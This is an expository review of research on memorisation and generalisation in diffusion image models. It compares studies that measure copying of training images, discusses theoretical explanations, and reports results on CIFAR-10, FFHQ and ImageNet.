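Yi and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10. They ran this network and the exact minimiser through 50 deterministic steps from the same 50,000 noise vectors. The two models were close at each step, but their differences accumulated and led to different final images. Nearly all of the minimiser's images were in the training set, but almost none of the network's were.

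Yi and colleagues also started generation partway through, from real images with noise added. Both the network and the minimiser recovered the originals when the images came from the training set, but only the network came close when they came from the test set. Yi and colleagues use this to explain why real diffusion models occasionally copy training images: a sample may pass close to a noisy training image late in generation, when too few steps remain for the differences to build up. They expect this to be rare because noisy training images fill so little of a high-dimensional space.

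Some researchers conclude that a diffusion network generates new images because training stops short of the exact minimum. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) supports this with a proof for data from well-separated clusters. The true score, which would generate the target distribution, has a higher training loss than the exact minimiser, which copies the training images. The difference is of order d/σ² at small noise variances σ², unless the number of training images is exponential in d.

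Chen, Zhu and Shkurti cite a 2022 analysis by Pidstrigach of how far from the minimum a network must be to avoid pure copying. According to the analysis, a certain accumulated measure of the network's error must be infinite. Even a fixed, finite error e in the guessed clean image can be enough, because it becomes an error of about e/σ² in the score, which grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

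Kaiser and Kollmann study a simple error that has this effect. They blur every training point with Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ and compute the best guess for the blurred data. As the noise level falls well below δ, the guess approaches x, so the sampler stops moving before it reaches a training point. A small error can therefore prevent exact copying, as Yi and colleagues thought. But a perfect sampler for the blurred data outputs training points plus noise of size δ. If the training points are far apart, these outputs are only noisy copies, so the absence of exact copies is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond its training set.

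The more useful question is which property of networks keeps them away from the minimiser. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* suggests two candidates:

- **Size.** A network whose width grows roughly in proportion to n can imitate the minimiser. The abstract says that imitation requires such growth, but the theorem shows only that this size is enough. The corresponding size for the true score is about ε^(−d/4) for an error of ε and a density with two derivatives. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.1 that is 10^768, so the theorem does not show that the true score is easier to represent.
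- **Smoothness.** At low noise the minimiser's score becomes extremely steep between training points, with a slope of order 1/σ⁴. For Gaussian data the true score has a bounded slope. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, keeps a network smooth. In simulations with 3,200 training points, a suitable amount of it prevented copying and improved the likelihood.

The evidence for smoothness is better, though it comes from simulated clusters.

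### The alternative objective and the supposed trade-off

Yi and colleagues also proposed a training objective in which the network predicts the noise between two noisy versions of an image, xₛ and xₜ, instead of between the clean image and xₜ. They argue that the exact minimiser of this objective contains only noisy versions of the training images, so it should not copy. Networks trained on the old and new objectives followed similar paths during generation, which Yi and colleagues take as further evidence that the ordinary network generalizes.

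But if training draws a new xₛ each time, the two objectives have the same exact minimiser, up to a known scale factor. A lemma in the paper implies this by showing that the average noise direction at xₜ does not depend on s. The new objective then has the same problem with copying as the old one, and the similarity between the two networks is not evidence about whether they generalize.

The images got worse, with FID rising from 3.17 to 11.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.91 to 108.73 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Yi and colleagues speculate that noisier images improve generalization but increase the optimization error, and infer a trade-off between the two.

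These results don't show a trade-off, because the comparison doesn't measure any gain in generalization. Noise moves an image away from the training set without making it more original. A simpler explanation is that the new objective is harder to train on. If xₛ and xₜ are neighbouring steps, the prediction target has variance 1/βₜ, which can reach 10,000, compared with 1 in ordinary training.

In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off more directly. Below a chosen noise level, they trained the network normally. Above it, they trained the network on only one noisy version of each image, made before training started. With fresh noise each time, a network could average the noise away and recover the clean image. A single noisy version does not contain enough information for that.

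They tuned the noise level to match the FID of ordinary training, then used DINOv2 embeddings to count outputs nearly identical to a training image. FFHQ is another portrait dataset.

| Training set | FID, ordinary | FID, new method | Copies, ordinary | Copies, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 images | 25.1 | 23.9 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43.4% | 26.3% |
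| CIFAR-10, 3,000 images | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| FFHQ, 300 images | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| FFHQ, 1,000 images | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |

For small training sets, ordinary training therefore copies more than its image quality requires. The result is stronger because FID tends to favour copying. Shah and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that memorising should help only at low noise levels, where the model adds fine detail. A model may need to memorise an image that is the only example of its kind, but strong noise makes different kinds of image overlap. They do not prove that the complete method avoids copying, and the method offers no privacy guarantee. On its own, it also did little to reduce copying in a text-to-image model, where the prompt itself can trigger a copy.

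### When trained networks do copy

The 2023 experiments used a single training set size, so they could not show how much the result depends on it. In *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, a diffusion transformer was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 74 per cent of its outputs were copies of training images. An output counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was at most a third of its distance to the second nearest. Removing a fifth of the network's attention heads and training it a little longer reduced the share of copies to 69 per cent and slightly improved the FID.

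Pai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. Each network almost always copied training images when the training set was small and never did once it was large enough. Larger networks needed more images before they stopped copying. The finding of Yi and colleagues therefore holds for a moderately sized network with a large training set, but not for trained diffusion models in general.

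As the number of training images grew and copying declined, FID improved, then worsened just after copying stopped, then improved again. It improved at first because a larger set of copies covers more of the target distribution. When it worsened, the images were new but blurred. Quality and novelty may therefore trade off around the transition, but more data improves both.

Pai and colleagues also predicted the outcome for their largest network with 250,000 images, a combination they had not yet tried. As predicted, it made no copies, and its FID was within 15 per cent of the forecast. These forecasts rely on an observed relationship between copying and mutual information that is much tighter than the bound they proved. In the Gaussian example with 48 nats, the bound allows almost any share of copies even though the generator doesn't concentrate on its training points, so high mutual information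 does not prove that copying occurs.

Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how long it trains. Kaiser and Kollmann cite two 2025 studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, which found that the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set. If copying began after 100,000 training steps with 5,000 images, it would begin after about a million with 50,000. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, calls this "a race between memorization and generalization". The error that kept Yi and colleagues' network from copying may therefore have been temporary, and a "sufficiently trained" network may be one whose training stopped before copying began.

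### Bias towards the training set without copies

A network can perform differently on its training images without reproducing any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann added the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen validation images, and measured how well networks restored each. Errors were lower on the training images, mainly at intermediate noise levels. The gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. Eventually the networks overfit in the ordinary way, with validation error rising while training error kept falling.

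They found a related bias during generation. At intermediate steps, they measured the average similarity between the network's guess of the clean image and the 20 nearest training images of the same class, and did the same with the 20 nearest validation images. The guesses were closer to the training images, and the difference grew as training continued. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, so a test that used only those images would have missed the change.

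If the two sets have the same size, this comparison has the form E g(z, S) − E g(z, S′), where the test function g is the average similarity to the 20 nearest images. This is the quantity inside the generalization error of Yi and colleagues. The comparison supports their decision to let test functions depend on the training set. It also shows that searching the training set for generated images, as they did, was too coarse a check to establish that the network depends little on its data.

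An average over all outputs can also hide copying that affects only some images. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that models often reproduce only part of their training set, and links this to how densely the data cover each region. Researchers disagree about which images models are most likely to memorise. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues that they are the typical ones, but also describes work by Pham and colleagues that suggests isolated images are easier to memorise.

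Copying can also depend on what the user asks for. As Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into more classes, the gap between training and validation errors widened. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which each training image has its own informative 8-by-8 condition. The model copies the matching image when given a condition from the training set, but when given a new condition, it produces new images that fit the condition and are nearly identical to one another. Searching those new images for copies would not detect that the model has lost almost all variety.
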